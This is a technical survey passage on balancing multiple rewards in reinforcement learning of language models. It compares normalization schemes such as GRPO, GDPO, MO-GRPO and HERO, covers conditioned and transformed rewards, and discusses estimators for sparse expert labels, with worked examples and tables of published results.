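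*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) uses fixed scales, like those in MO-GRPO's ablation. It computes each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance because these statistics fluctuate too much early in training. In the programming example, scales of 0.14 for the tests and 0.25 for the grader give the tests 94% of the variance. But dividing by fixed scales only changes the coefficients, here from 0.8 and 0.2 to 5.7 and 0.8, and the tests' share exceeds 99% by the time half the programs pass.

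The next table shows the tests' share of the squared advantages under each method, with a 2% pass rate and groups of eight. It leaves out chance correlations within groups.

| Method | Tests' share |
|---|---|
| DVAO | 11% |
| MO-GRPO, equal coefficients | 13% |
| GRPO | 14% |
| GDPO | 70% |
| CorrGRPO | 73% |
| Raw sum, one divisor per batch | 83% |
| Fixed scale for each reward | 94% |

These shares do not predict which method trains the best model. DVAO ranks lowest here, but it outperformed GDPO on tasks where the rewards were less sparse than in this example.

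Other proposals adjust the coefficients during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* adds a factor to each reward that depends on how far the model has mastered it. Without that factor, the method reduces to GDPO. *SAW* (2026) changes the weights according to the stage of training. On the tool-calling task, it found that the correctness reward leveled off early under GRPO while the format reward kept changing.

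### Noise, duplicates and deliberate differences in scale

Dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges noise along with any real differences. *RAGEN-2* proves that after group normalization, the minimum error of a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. The proof covers a single reward, but GDPO and MO-GRPO divide each reward in the blend in the same way.

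Suppose we add a style score to the programming blend with a coefficient of 0.2, and every program scores about 0.95 on it, with random noise of 0.001. In the raw sum, the style score accounts for 0.0003% of the variance. After per-reward normalization, it accounts for about 20% of the squared advantages, and that entire share is noise.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO for training, describes the constant $\varepsilon$ as a guard against near-zero variance in a single reward. But the constant helps only when the spread is about as small as $\varepsilon$. With MO-GRPO's value of 0.0001, it shrinks the style score's normalized values by only 9%, and the 20% figure already includes this reduction.

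The same amplification can be useful when a reward rarely varies but is reliable. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, notes that a reward for avoiding safety violations can have little variance and still influence the policy under GDPO, because its normalized advantages are large. Such a reward can't be distinguished from the noisy style score by standard deviation alone. *MO-GRPO* says equal coefficients can be a problem when rewards differ in reliability or importance, and suggests coefficients that reflect confidence in each reward.

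Normalizing each reward separately doesn't correct for duplicate rewards. Two identical graders still act as one with twice the coefficient, so adding a copy of the grader lowers the tests' share from 70% to 37%. With raw rewards and a batch-wide divisor, the share would fall from 83% to 56%. Partial duplicates are common in practice. In Hu and colleagues' setup, for example, a program that does not parse also fails the checks for compiling, running and passing the tests.

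Per-reward normalization discards differences in scale that the designer intended. For example, if a penalty for data loss ranges from 0 to 10 and a penalty for untidy formatting ranges from 0 to 0.1, MO-GRPO gives them equal influence wherever both vary. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) rejects separate normalization for this reason. It scales all reward components by one number per batch, which gives their sum a variance of 1 and preserves the ratios between them.

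### Where training comes to rest

Separate normalization can also change which compromise a policy eventually reaches. Consider a single prompt with a very large group. Let $J_k$ be the policy's expected value of reward $k$, and $\sigma_k$ that reward's standard deviation under the policy. By the policy-gradient formula, each normalized reward contributes $\nabla J_k / \sigma_k$ to the average update, so training can come to rest only where

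$$\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\nabla J_k = 0$$

A policy that maximizes the weighted sum of rewards as written instead satisfies $\sum_k w_k \nabla J_k = 0$. Adding the rewards before normalizing preserves this condition in a large group, because dividing the whole sum by a single number does not change the update's direction.

In *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) express the change as a new set of coefficients,

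$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j w_j/\sigma_j}$$

which match the original ones only if all rewards with nonzero coefficients have the same spread. If every spread is different, the only unaffected blends are those that contain a single reward. The distortion of any coefficient is at most the ratio of the largest spread to the smallest. The spreads depend on the policy, so the coefficients change as the policy learns.

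For example, suppose a model can put more work into its answers by raising a setting $x$ between 0 and 1. It solves the problem with probability $0.5\sqrt{x}$ and stays within a length limit with probability $1-x$. Both rewards are pass/fail and have equal coefficients. Their expected sum is highest at $x = 0.0625$, where the model solves 12.5% of problems and meets the limit 93.8% of the time. With separate normalization, training settles at about $x = 0.017$, where the model solves only 6.6% of problems and meets the limit 98.3% of the time. At that point the length reward has about half the spread of the correctness reward, so normalization nearly doubles the length reward's weight relative to correctness.

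With pass/fail rewards, training still has a fixed objective, because $\sigma_k$ depends only on the pass rate. As in GRPO with a single reward, the objective replaces each pass rate $p_k$ with $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$. With graded rewards, training may not have a fixed objective, because two policies with the same average scores can have different spreads, and therefore different effective coefficients.

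*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) argues for separate normalization when the coefficients are not fixed. Its method gives each constraint, such as a limit on how often an agent may touch lava in a simulated grid, a coefficient that rises while the agent violates the constraint too often and falls otherwise. If the code adds the rewards before normalizing them, changing one coefficient also changes the divisor shared by all the rewards. This affects only the size of the update within a group, but it can also change the balance between rewards across groups with different divisors.

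Girgis and colleagues tested both approaches in the grid, on a driving benchmark and on mathematical reasoning. Separate normalization kept agents closer to their constraints, and they performed the tasks equally well or better. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate normalization does not preserve the original objective exactly.

Rownak and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a simulated hybrid truck. A single policy receives a set of preferences over six costs, including fuel, battery wear and emissions, and must end each trip with the battery within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. They normalized after applying the preferences. In a representative run, the truck met the charge target on six driving routes for all 32 sets of preferences they tried. When they normalized each cost separately instead, the truck finished up to 0.3 points above the permitted range,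 and its behavior varied little with the preferences. They trained this variant only once.

In Girgis and colleagues' method, an adaptive coefficient can compensate for a distorted scale because it keeps rising until the agent meets the constraint. But the preferences in the truck experiment and the 0.8 and 0.2 in the programming example are fixed inputs, so nothing corrects them when normalization changes their effect.

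## How can a dense score be kept from overruling a sparse check?

Coefficients and normalization set a ratio between rewards, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. If a grader's scores have no upper limit, which is common for learned reward models, a program that fails its tests can still earn more than one that passes. An engineer may instead want to rank programs by test result first and use the grader's score only to break ties.

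### Separate ranges for passing and failing answers

HERO, a method from Meta, builds this order into the size of the rewards. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, designed it to combine a correctness check with a learned reward model. For each prompt, HERO separates the answers that pass the check from those that fail, and rescales the reward model's scores within each set. If $s$ is an answer's score, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in its set, the reward is

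$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \varepsilon} & \text{if the answer fails} \\[2ex] 1-\beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \varepsilon} & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

Failing answers get rewards between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and passing ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. If $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1, every passing answer gets a higher reward than every failing one. The table shows a group of four answers with $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$.

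| Answer | Check | Reward model's score | Plain sum | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.05 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.05 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |

In the plain sum, A ranks first although it failed the check, and D only ties with B although it passed. With HERO, subtracting the group's mean reward of 0.5 gives A, B, C and D advantages of −0.45, −0.55, 0.55 and 0.45. The rescaling stretches scores to the full range, so A and B would get the same rewards even if their scores differed by only 0.001. If only one answer passes, it gets 0.95 because there is no other passing score to compare it with.

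HERO then multiplies all rewards in a group by a weight that depends on how much the reward model's scores vary:

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + \exp(-k(\sigma_u - \bar\sigma))}$$

Here $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the group's original scores, $\bar\sigma$ is its running average, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight changes. The paper's main text gives limits of 0.5 and 2, while its appendix gives 0.4 and 3. The weight is meant to emphasize prompts whose answers get widely differing scores from the reward model. But it also multiplies the check's contribution, so a group with a rare success gets less weight if the reward model scores all its answers alike.

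### When every answer fails

If all four answers in the example fail, their rewards are 0.05, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.05. The model can learn from this group, which it couldn't do with the check alone. But GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, here 0.038, would give answer A an advantage of 1.43, compared with only 1.09 for the best passing answer in the mixed group. The division cancels $\alpha$, as it cancels a small coefficient on a grader in any all-fail group.

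The division would also cancel the prompt weight, which multiplies every reward in the group. A reader pointed this out on the Hugging Face page for *Hybrid Reinforcement*, and an author replied that the team had removed the normalization during training and forgotten to mention it. Without the division, the best answer in the all-fail group has an advantage of 0.055, compared with 0.55 for the best passing answer in the mixed group.

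Dividing by the group's standard deviation greatly reduces the tests' influence in the programming example, with its 2% pass rate and groups of eight. If the grader's scores are roughly normally distributed and the prompt weights are left out, the tests account for about 94% of the squared advantages under HERO without the division, and just under 15% with it. The tests already account for 83% when the raw rewards are simply added without the division, so dropping the division provides most of the protection.

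Ranking every passing answer above every failing one also doesn't guarantee that training favors the policy that passes more often. Recall the two styles of program, polished ones that always fail and plain ones that pass 10% of the time, with the grader preferring the polished style. In a group containing both, HERO gives a polished program 0.05, a failing plain program −0.05 and a passing plain program 0.95. The plain style averages

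$$0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times (-0.05) = 0.05$$

which is exactly what the polished style earns. If the plain style passed less than 10% of the time, HERO would favor the style that never passes. The raw blend with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 would do so only below 2.5%, because it does not stretch the grader's small preference to fill a fixed range.

### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues trained two language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each training run used one of three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. One set had answers that a rule-based check could easily verify, one had answers in formats that the check tended to reject, and one was an even mixture. The baselines used only the check or only the reward model. The table gives average scores on four easily verified benchmarks, then on two that needed another language model as judge.

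| Model and training problems | Reward model only | Check only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| 4 billion, hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| 4 billion, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| 8 billion, easy to verify | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| 8 billion, hard to verify | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
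| 8 billion, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO had the highest average in all twelve comparisons. In the 2026 conference version of *Hybrid Reinforcement*, the team explains the smaller gains on hard-to-verify problems by noting that many of those prompts fail the check on every answer, which weakens the signal. That fits the smaller model, but the larger one gained most from exactly those problems. (The smaller model's reward-model-only scores on all four easily verified benchmarks are identical for the hard and mixed sets, which may be a copying error.)

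Part of the benefit probably comes from correct answers that the check rejects, because the dense score can favor some of them over other rejected answers. On 750 answers to hard-to-verify problems, one version of the check accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The reward model, with a low threshold, accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

The ablations are consistent with this. They used the 4-billion-parameter model and the easily verified problems. The second column covers only HardVerify-Math, one of the two judged benchmarks.

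| Where the dense score applies | Easily verified benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Passing answers only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Failing answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Widening the range from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the two scores to 59.4 and 68.6. With mixed training problems, a range of 0.1 worked best. The prompt weights added 1.2 and 3.8 points. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one raised the first score by 0.8 and lowered the second by 1.8.

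The best plain blend scored only slightly higher than the check alone. With the check's coefficient at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the blends averaged 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9 on the easily verified benchmarks, compared with 58.3 for the check alone. In a reply on Hugging Face, the author didn't specify whether the blends were also trained without the division. If the blends were trained with it, some of HERO's lead may come from leaving it out.

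In a further experiment, training on hard-to-verify problems used the reward model alone, without a check. The reward model's average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, but accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75% to almost zero over the last 100 of those steps.

### Paying the dense reward only after success

A stricter approach withholds the dense reward from any answer that fails the check, so a style that never passes can't outscore one that sometimes does, however highly the grader rates it. Liu and colleagues give the dense reward only if the answer's score on the more important reward reaches a set threshold. In the example of the two styles, polished programs now get no reward, while plain ones average 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.09.

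Conditioning also changes how large an easier reward must be before a model scores higher by giving up accuracy for it. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 10% of the time with a long answer and 2% of the time within a length limit. Correctness earns 1 and meeting the limit earns $w$. With separate rewards, long answers average 0.10 and short ones $0.02 + w$, so short answers score higher once $w$ exceeds 0.08. If only correct answers can earn the length reward, short answers average $0.02(1 + w)$ and score higher only when $w$ exceeds 4. The low threshold with separate rewards helps to explain why halving the length coefficient had so little effect in Liu and colleagues' earlier experiments.

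They repeated those experiments with a conditioned length reward, using the same 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, followed by the share of answers over the limit. Before training, the model's average accuracy was 68.0%, and 54.2% of its answers were over the limit.

| Length coefficient | GRPO, separate | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, separate | GDPO, conditioned |
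|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% / 0.9% | 68.3% / 10.7% | 68.8% / 0.2% | 70.4% / 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 67.8% / 1.0% | 70.0% / 14.6% | 68.7% / 0.5% | 70.4% / 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% / 0.9% | 70.4% / 17.1% | 68.6% / 0.5% | 70.8% / 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8% / 2.1% | 70.6% / 20.2% | 69.3% / 1.6% | 71.2% / 13.8% |

With the conditioned reward, each cut in the coefficient loosened the length constraint, as expected. Accuracy dropped only slightly early in training and then recovered. On AIME, at a coefficient of 1, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Some of the accuracy gain may come from longer answers. The normalization still mattered, since GDPO reached 70.4% average accuracy with 4.9% of answers over the limit, while GRPO matched that accuracy with 17.1% over the limit.

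The drawback is that the dense reward provides no guidance before the first success. In the programming example, all eight programs fail in 85% of groups, so every reward there is now zero. In another 14%, one program passes. GRPO gives that program an advantage of 2.65 whatever its grader score, because the other seven rewards are all zero. The grader can therefore influence only the remaining 1% of groups, in which at least two programs pass.

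Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment doesn't measure this drawback. Their model could already solve 55% of AIME problems before training, and their code filtered out groups with identical rewards. In their programming experiments, they conditioned only the length reward, so the model could still learn from partly working programs.

### Limiting the gain from a high score

An earlier method shrinks the benefit of improving an answer that is already good. It applies to reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one answer to another is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers' scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer good if people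 would prefer it to a reference answer with score $r_{\text{ref}}$. They then train on

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good.

The choice follows from the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a penalty of strength $\gamma$, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $\exp(u/\gamma)$. When $\gamma$ is 1, the formula for $u$ makes this factor proportional to the probability that the answer is good. The best policy is then the original model's distribution over answers, conditioned on the answer being good.

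The slope of $u$ is one minus the probability that the answer is good. An extra point of score adds almost a full point to $u$ when the answer is far below the reference, but only about 0.01 when people would prefer the answer 99% of the time. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With $\gamma = 1$, training on the original scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01.

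If the judgments are independent for a given prompt and answer, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in every respect. For example, an answer that beats each of its two references 90% of the time has the same total raw score as one that beats them 45% and 99% of the time. Under the transformed sum, the first answer is 1.8 times as likely as the second to be good in both respects. Reference answers replace coefficients in balancing the rewards, since a lower reference for one reward makes that reward level off sooner and shifts training toward the other.

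Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless. They compared the transformed sum with the best weighted sum of the original scores, after trying coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9. At a given distance from the original model, the transformed sum produced more answers that improved on both qualities. It also did better when they skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 sampled answers. In separate runs with one reward, the transformation reduced shortcuts such as writing lists or telling users to consult a professional. For helpfulness, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, but using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made results worse.

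When a dense score is added to a sparse check, this transformation limits only how much the score can raise the total. An answer at the reference has $u = -0.69$ and no answer can exceed 0, so improving on the reference adds at most 0.69. If passing the check is worth 1 point, that improvement can't make up for failing it. But $u$ has no lower limit, so a passing answer with a very poor score can still rank below a failing one. Dividing by a group's standard deviation would undo the flattening. The answers at 99% and 99.9% differ by only 0.009 in $u$, but in a group of two they would get the same advantages as any other unequal pair.

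### Limiting how far each reward can move the policy

MO-MPO, an older algorithm for robot control, takes reward units out of the balance altogether. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020), the engineer gives each reward $k$ a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far it may move the policy, measured by KL divergence. A separate critic for each reward estimates the value $Q_k$ of each action. The algorithm then calculates the policy that this reward alone would ask for:

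$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right)$$

It chooses the temperature $\eta_k$ so that the average divergence between $q_k$ and the old policy meets the limit. Finally, it fits one new policy to all the $q_k$ by supervised learning, with another limit on the total change.

Multiplying a reward by ten makes both $Q_k$ and the temperature that meets the limit ten times larger, so $q_k$ stays the same. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions with equal probability. The task reward favors the first action and has a divergence limit of 0.1, while an energy penalty favors the second and has a limit of 0.01. The task reward's $q_k$ gives the first action a probability of 72%, and the penalty's $q_k$ gives the second a probability of 57%, whether the two actions' rewards differ by 0.001 or 1,000. Before the limit on total change is applied,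 the fitted policy is the average of these two distributions and takes the first action about 57% of the time. The task reward's limit is ten times larger than the penalty's, but it shifts the probabilities only about three times as far because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that their method outperformed weighted sums on several difficult robot-control tasks. On a standard benchmark, it also found every policy that could not be improved on one reward without doing worse on another.

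MO-MPO balances the rewards rather than ranking them strictly, so the energy penalty still pulls against the task. It also shares a weakness with per-reward normalization. Before the first success, the critic for a sparse reward has only zeros to predict, so its estimates differ only by error. If the algorithm uses the full limit, it lowers the temperature until those errors move the policy as far as a real signal could. Once successes occur, averaging the limit over situations helps. Situations where the choice of action most affects success can use most of the limit, whereas dividing by each group's standard deviation gives every group with any variation the same total.

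## How can the balance be tracked when expert rewards are few?

Any method of balancing rewards needs reward values, and a human expert cannot review every program the way a test suite can. Suppose an expert's verdict replaces the tests in the programming example. The expert would approve 2% of the programs if they reviewed every program, but they review only a random 5%. The grader still scores every program, and the coefficients are still 0.8 and 0.2.

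A missing score is unknown and might be high, unlike the zeros of a sparse reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a paper on exploration, draws this distinction and gives unobserved rewards a special symbol instead of a number.

### Recording missing scores as zero

Training code that expects a number for every answer may simply fill in zeros. Let $q$ be the fraction of programs that the expert reviews, and let $o$ be 1 for a reviewed program and 0 for any other. The code then trains on $o\,r$ instead of the verdict $r$. For a given program, this averages

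$$\mathbb{E}[o\,r \mid r] = q\,r$$

so before any normalization, the expert's coefficient shrinks from 0.8 to 0.04, a fifth of the grader's.

The zeros also create false differences within groups. If two programs are equally good and the expert reviews and approves only one, that program gets 1 and the unreviewed one gets 0. With a true approval rate of $p$, the chance that a program recorded as zero deserved approval is $p(1-q)/(1-pq)$. This chance is 2% at an approval rate of 2%, 49% at 50%, and 98% at 98%. Filling in zeros is therefore nearly harmless to the ranking early in training, when few programs deserve approval, but the zeros are almost always wrong late in training. At an approval rate of 98%, a group of eight with a single review usually gives the reviewed program an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven −0.38, even though all eight are of the same quality.

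These errors cancel over many groups if the expert picks programs at random. If the expert tends to pick programs the grader rates highly, the policy is also rewarded for writing programs that get reviewed. Giving unreviewed programs a zero is even worse on a scale from 1 to 10, because it ranks them all below the lowest-rated reviewed program.

Replacing missing rewards with zeros can still work well in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of past behavior. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave all unlabeled data the lowest possible reward, and this often beat methods that learn to predict the missing rewards. Zeros work, for example, when the labeled data is a uniform random sample of the whole, because every expected reward shrinks by the same factor and the best policy stays the same.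 When expert rewards are blended with a grader's, however, only the expert's rewards shrink, so the balance shifts toward the grader.

### Dividing by the review probability

The standard repair is to divide each observed score by its probability of being observed. This inverse-probability estimate, $\hat r = o\,r/q$, is 20 for an approved program that the expert reviewed and 0 for all others. Its average is the true reward. Since $o^2 = o$, its variance is

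$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{q} - \mathbb{E}[r]^2 = \operatorname{Var}(r) + \mathbb{E}[r^2]\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

In the example this is 0.0196 + 0.02 × 19, or about 0.40, which is twenty times the variance of the complete verdicts. The division restores the coefficient of 0.8 but also amplifies the noise. It makes the expert's share of the variance appear to be 99% instead of 83%, although only 5% of the variance in $\hat r$ comes from real differences between programs.

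*A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding policy gradient for data collected by an older policy. In this version, the probability of observing a reward can vary between situations but must be above zero in all of them. If it also depends on the answer, the code needs a probability for each answer.

### Correcting a proxy score

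A score that is available for every answer can reduce the noise. Let $f$ be such a proxy, for example a model's prediction of the expert's verdict. The corrected-proxy estimate is

$$\hat r = f + \frac{o}{q}(r - f)$$

It uses the proxy everywhere and adds a correction wherever the expert has reviewed the answer. For a given answer, the correction averages $r - f$, so the proxy cancels and the estimate averages $r$ however biased the proxy is. The variance has the same form as before, with the proxy's error in place of the reward:

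$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) = \operatorname{Var}(r) + \mathbb{E}[(r-f)^2]\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

A pass/fail proxy that disagrees with the expert on 0.4% of programs cuts the variance from 0.40 to about 0.10. One that disagrees on 2% doesn't reduce the variance, since it is only as accurate as a proxy that rejects every program. The example's grader would raise the variance to 6.0, because its scores average 0.5 and are unrelated to the verdicts.

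Multiplying the proxy by a weight $\lambda$ in both places prevents this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to evaluation, notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and that a suitable $\lambda$ makes its variance no larger than with expert scores alone. The best weight for this estimate is $\mathbb{E}[rf]/\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, or 0.032 for the grader, which brings the variance back to 0.39. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) fits a separate weight for each pair of models that people compare, since a judge may be reliable on some pairs and useless on others.

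A grader can serve both as a proxy for the expert and as a reward in its own right. On average, its influence then comes only from its coefficient as a reward, which is 0.2.

### Reviewing whole groups

Group methods learn from comparisons, which need at least two scores. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO's gradient estimate, in a version without the standard deviation, is an average over pairs of answers. Each pair contributes

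$$\tfrac12 (R_i - R_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

where $s_i$ is the direction that makes answer $i$ more probable. If the expert reviews 5% of programs at random, only 5.7% of groups of eight contain two or more reviewed programs, and the average group contains 0.07 reviewed pairs. If the expert instead reviews all eight programs in 5% of the groups, the average is 1.4 pairs, twenty times as many for the same work. Groups with both a reviewed success and a reviewed failure rise from 0.24% to 0.75% of the total.

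Reviewing whole groups also requires smaller corrections. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAIR* that the divisor for a pair must be the probability of observing both answers. That probability is 0.05² with independent reviews, so each observed pair counts 400 times, but it is 0.05 with whole groups, so each pair counts 20 times.

The code has to apply this factor of 20 after group normalization, because normalization would cancel it if it were applied to the rewards. Without the factor, the expert's average share of the squared advantages is 0.7% under GRPO and 11% under GDPO, compared with 14% and 70% if the expert reviewed everything.

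For measuring the approval rate, scattered reviews are better. With 500 independent reviews and a true rate of 2%, the expert approves about ten programs, and the estimate has a relative standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 / 500}}{0.02} \approx 31\%$$

An error of that size in either direction would put the expert's calculated variance share between 78% and 87%. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 4,900 reviews. When the expert reviews whole groups, 500 reviews cover only about 63 prompts. If the model succeeds half the time on 4% of prompts and never on the rest, the relative error then doubles to 66%. If the expert reviews 5% of the 128 programs in each update, collecting 500 reviews takes 78 updates, and the policy changes during that time.

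### Tests in policy training

Few researchers have tried these estimators in policy training. Takehi and colleagues tested them on choices among 10 actions in a simulation and among 100 short videos on a real platform. By default, the target reward was visible in 20% of cases. Their method predicts the target from rewards that are always visible, such as clicks, and corrects the prediction where the target is known. It outperformed inverse-probability weighting and training on the always-visible rewards alone.

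In one study, the stated goal gave the dense rewards a weight of 0.3, but training with a different weight, tuned on held-out data, produced policies that scored better on that goal. When observations were scarce, including the dense rewards also improved the target reward. The sparse reward's gradient is so noisy that shifting weight away from it can remove more error than it adds. The best weights for training can therefore differ from those that describe what the engineer wants.

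The most direct test on language models is by Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, who observe that earlier work of this kind on language models was almost entirely about evaluation. They combine three gradients. Let $g_E$ be the gradient from expert scores on $n$ labeled prompts, $g_P$ the gradient from proxy scores on the same prompts, and $g_U$ the gradient from proxy scores on a larger set of unlabeled prompts. The update is

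$$\hat g = g_P + a\,(g_E - g_P) + b\,(g_U - g_P)$$

With $a = 1$ the proxy's bias cancels, whatever the value of $b$. But the variance then cannot fall below $S/n$, where $S$ is the part of the expert gradient's variance that the proxy gradient cannot predict. More unlabeled prompts do not help. Frankel and colleagues therefore accept some bias. If $B$ is the length of the proxy's average gradient error and unlabeled prompts are plentiful, the most accurate choice is

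$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

The fewer the labels, the more the proxy decides.

One study trained a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics using GRPO with groups of eight answers. A correctness check served as the expert and scored whole groups for 5%, 10% or 30% of the prompts, while a noisier reward model, the proxy, scored every answer. The two rewards were normalized separately because normalizing a mixture of them would break the correction. When every answer in a labeled group fails, the expert's advantages are zero and the correction subtracts the proxy's advantages, which counteracts the proxy's influence in similar unlabeled groups.

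Accuracy was 72.1% with 5% of prompts labeled and 75.2% with 30%. An unbiased version with $a = 1$ scored 1.5 to 2 points lower, and pooling the two kinds of scores did even worse. The experiment used an automatic check, so it did not include the disagreements and mistakes of human experts. It also used the reward model only as a substitute for the check, not as a second goal.

Other projects label some prompts and use the model's own majority answer in place of a label on the rest. *TraPO* (2025) came close to fully supervised training with 10% of the labels, and *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports surpassing it. These projects use the labels to guide training on the unlabeled prompts or to judge which self-generated rewards are reliable, rather than as a statistical correction.

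Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that training on majority answers improved results at first, then collapsed as errors reinforced themselves. Adding true answers for randomly chosen prompts did not prevent the collapse. It worked better to add them for the prompts where they would change the advantages most. But if only the highest-ranked prompts are labeled, the others have no chance of being labeled, so inverse-probability weighting can't be used. Labeling a small random sample as well would preserve an unbiased measurement.

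### How the balance drifts

Even with complete scores, the balance changes as the policy improves. The table extends the earlier comparison of the tests' share to a pass rate of 98%, using the same coefficients and groups of eight.

| Pass rate | Groups with identical test results | Raw sum, one divisor per batch | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 83% | 14% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 98% | 98% | 94% |
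| 98% | 85% | 83% | 14% | 70% |

The shares depend on $p(1-p)$ and on how often a group has mixed results, and both are the same at pass rates of 2% and 98%. An engineer who checked the balance only at the start and end of a run that went from one to the other would miss how it changed in between. The same share also has different effects at the two pass rates, since the grader's reward mostly improves programs that already work at 98% and mostly improves the appearance of programs that fail at 2%.

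### Dynamic reward weighting

Some methods change the coefficients during training to follow this drift. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that easy objectives level off early but keep the same weight. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three pass/fail rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and proposed two remedies.

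The simpler method keeps the engineer's coefficients and multiplies the total reward by a number between 0.5 and 2. The multiplier is larger when no earlier checkpoint matched or beat the latest one on every reward. But it is the same for all answers in a batch, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% when the coefficients favored accuracy but fell from 83.2% to 82.5% when they were equal. These differences may be variation between runs.

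The second method needs no coefficients from the engineer. It starts with equal weights and updates them by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\Big\langle \nabla J_i, \sum_k \nabla J_k\Big\rangle\right)$$

and then rescales them to add up to 1. Here $J_i$ is the expected value of reward $i$, and $\eta$ and $\mu$ control the speed. Apart from a common factor, the inner product is reward $i$'s gradient share in a blend with equal coefficients. The rule thus gives more weight to rewards that already have a large gradient share.

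In the experiment, the weight for conciseness fell from 1/3 to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO, the method matched the best fixed coefficients on accuracy, at 83.6%, while its answers averaged 650 tokens instead of 831 or more. With REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, accuracy was 80.2%, compared with at most 76.4% for fixed coefficients. These figures are averages over each run's best checkpoints. Gains were limited in two other models, where shorter answers meant lower accuracy.

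Lu and colleagues take a large gradient as a sign that the model still has much to learn. But a rare reward can have a small gradient because the model has hardly begun to learn it. In the three-answer bandit, their rule would shift weight from the sparse reward, which has 6% of the gradient, to the dense one, which has 94%.

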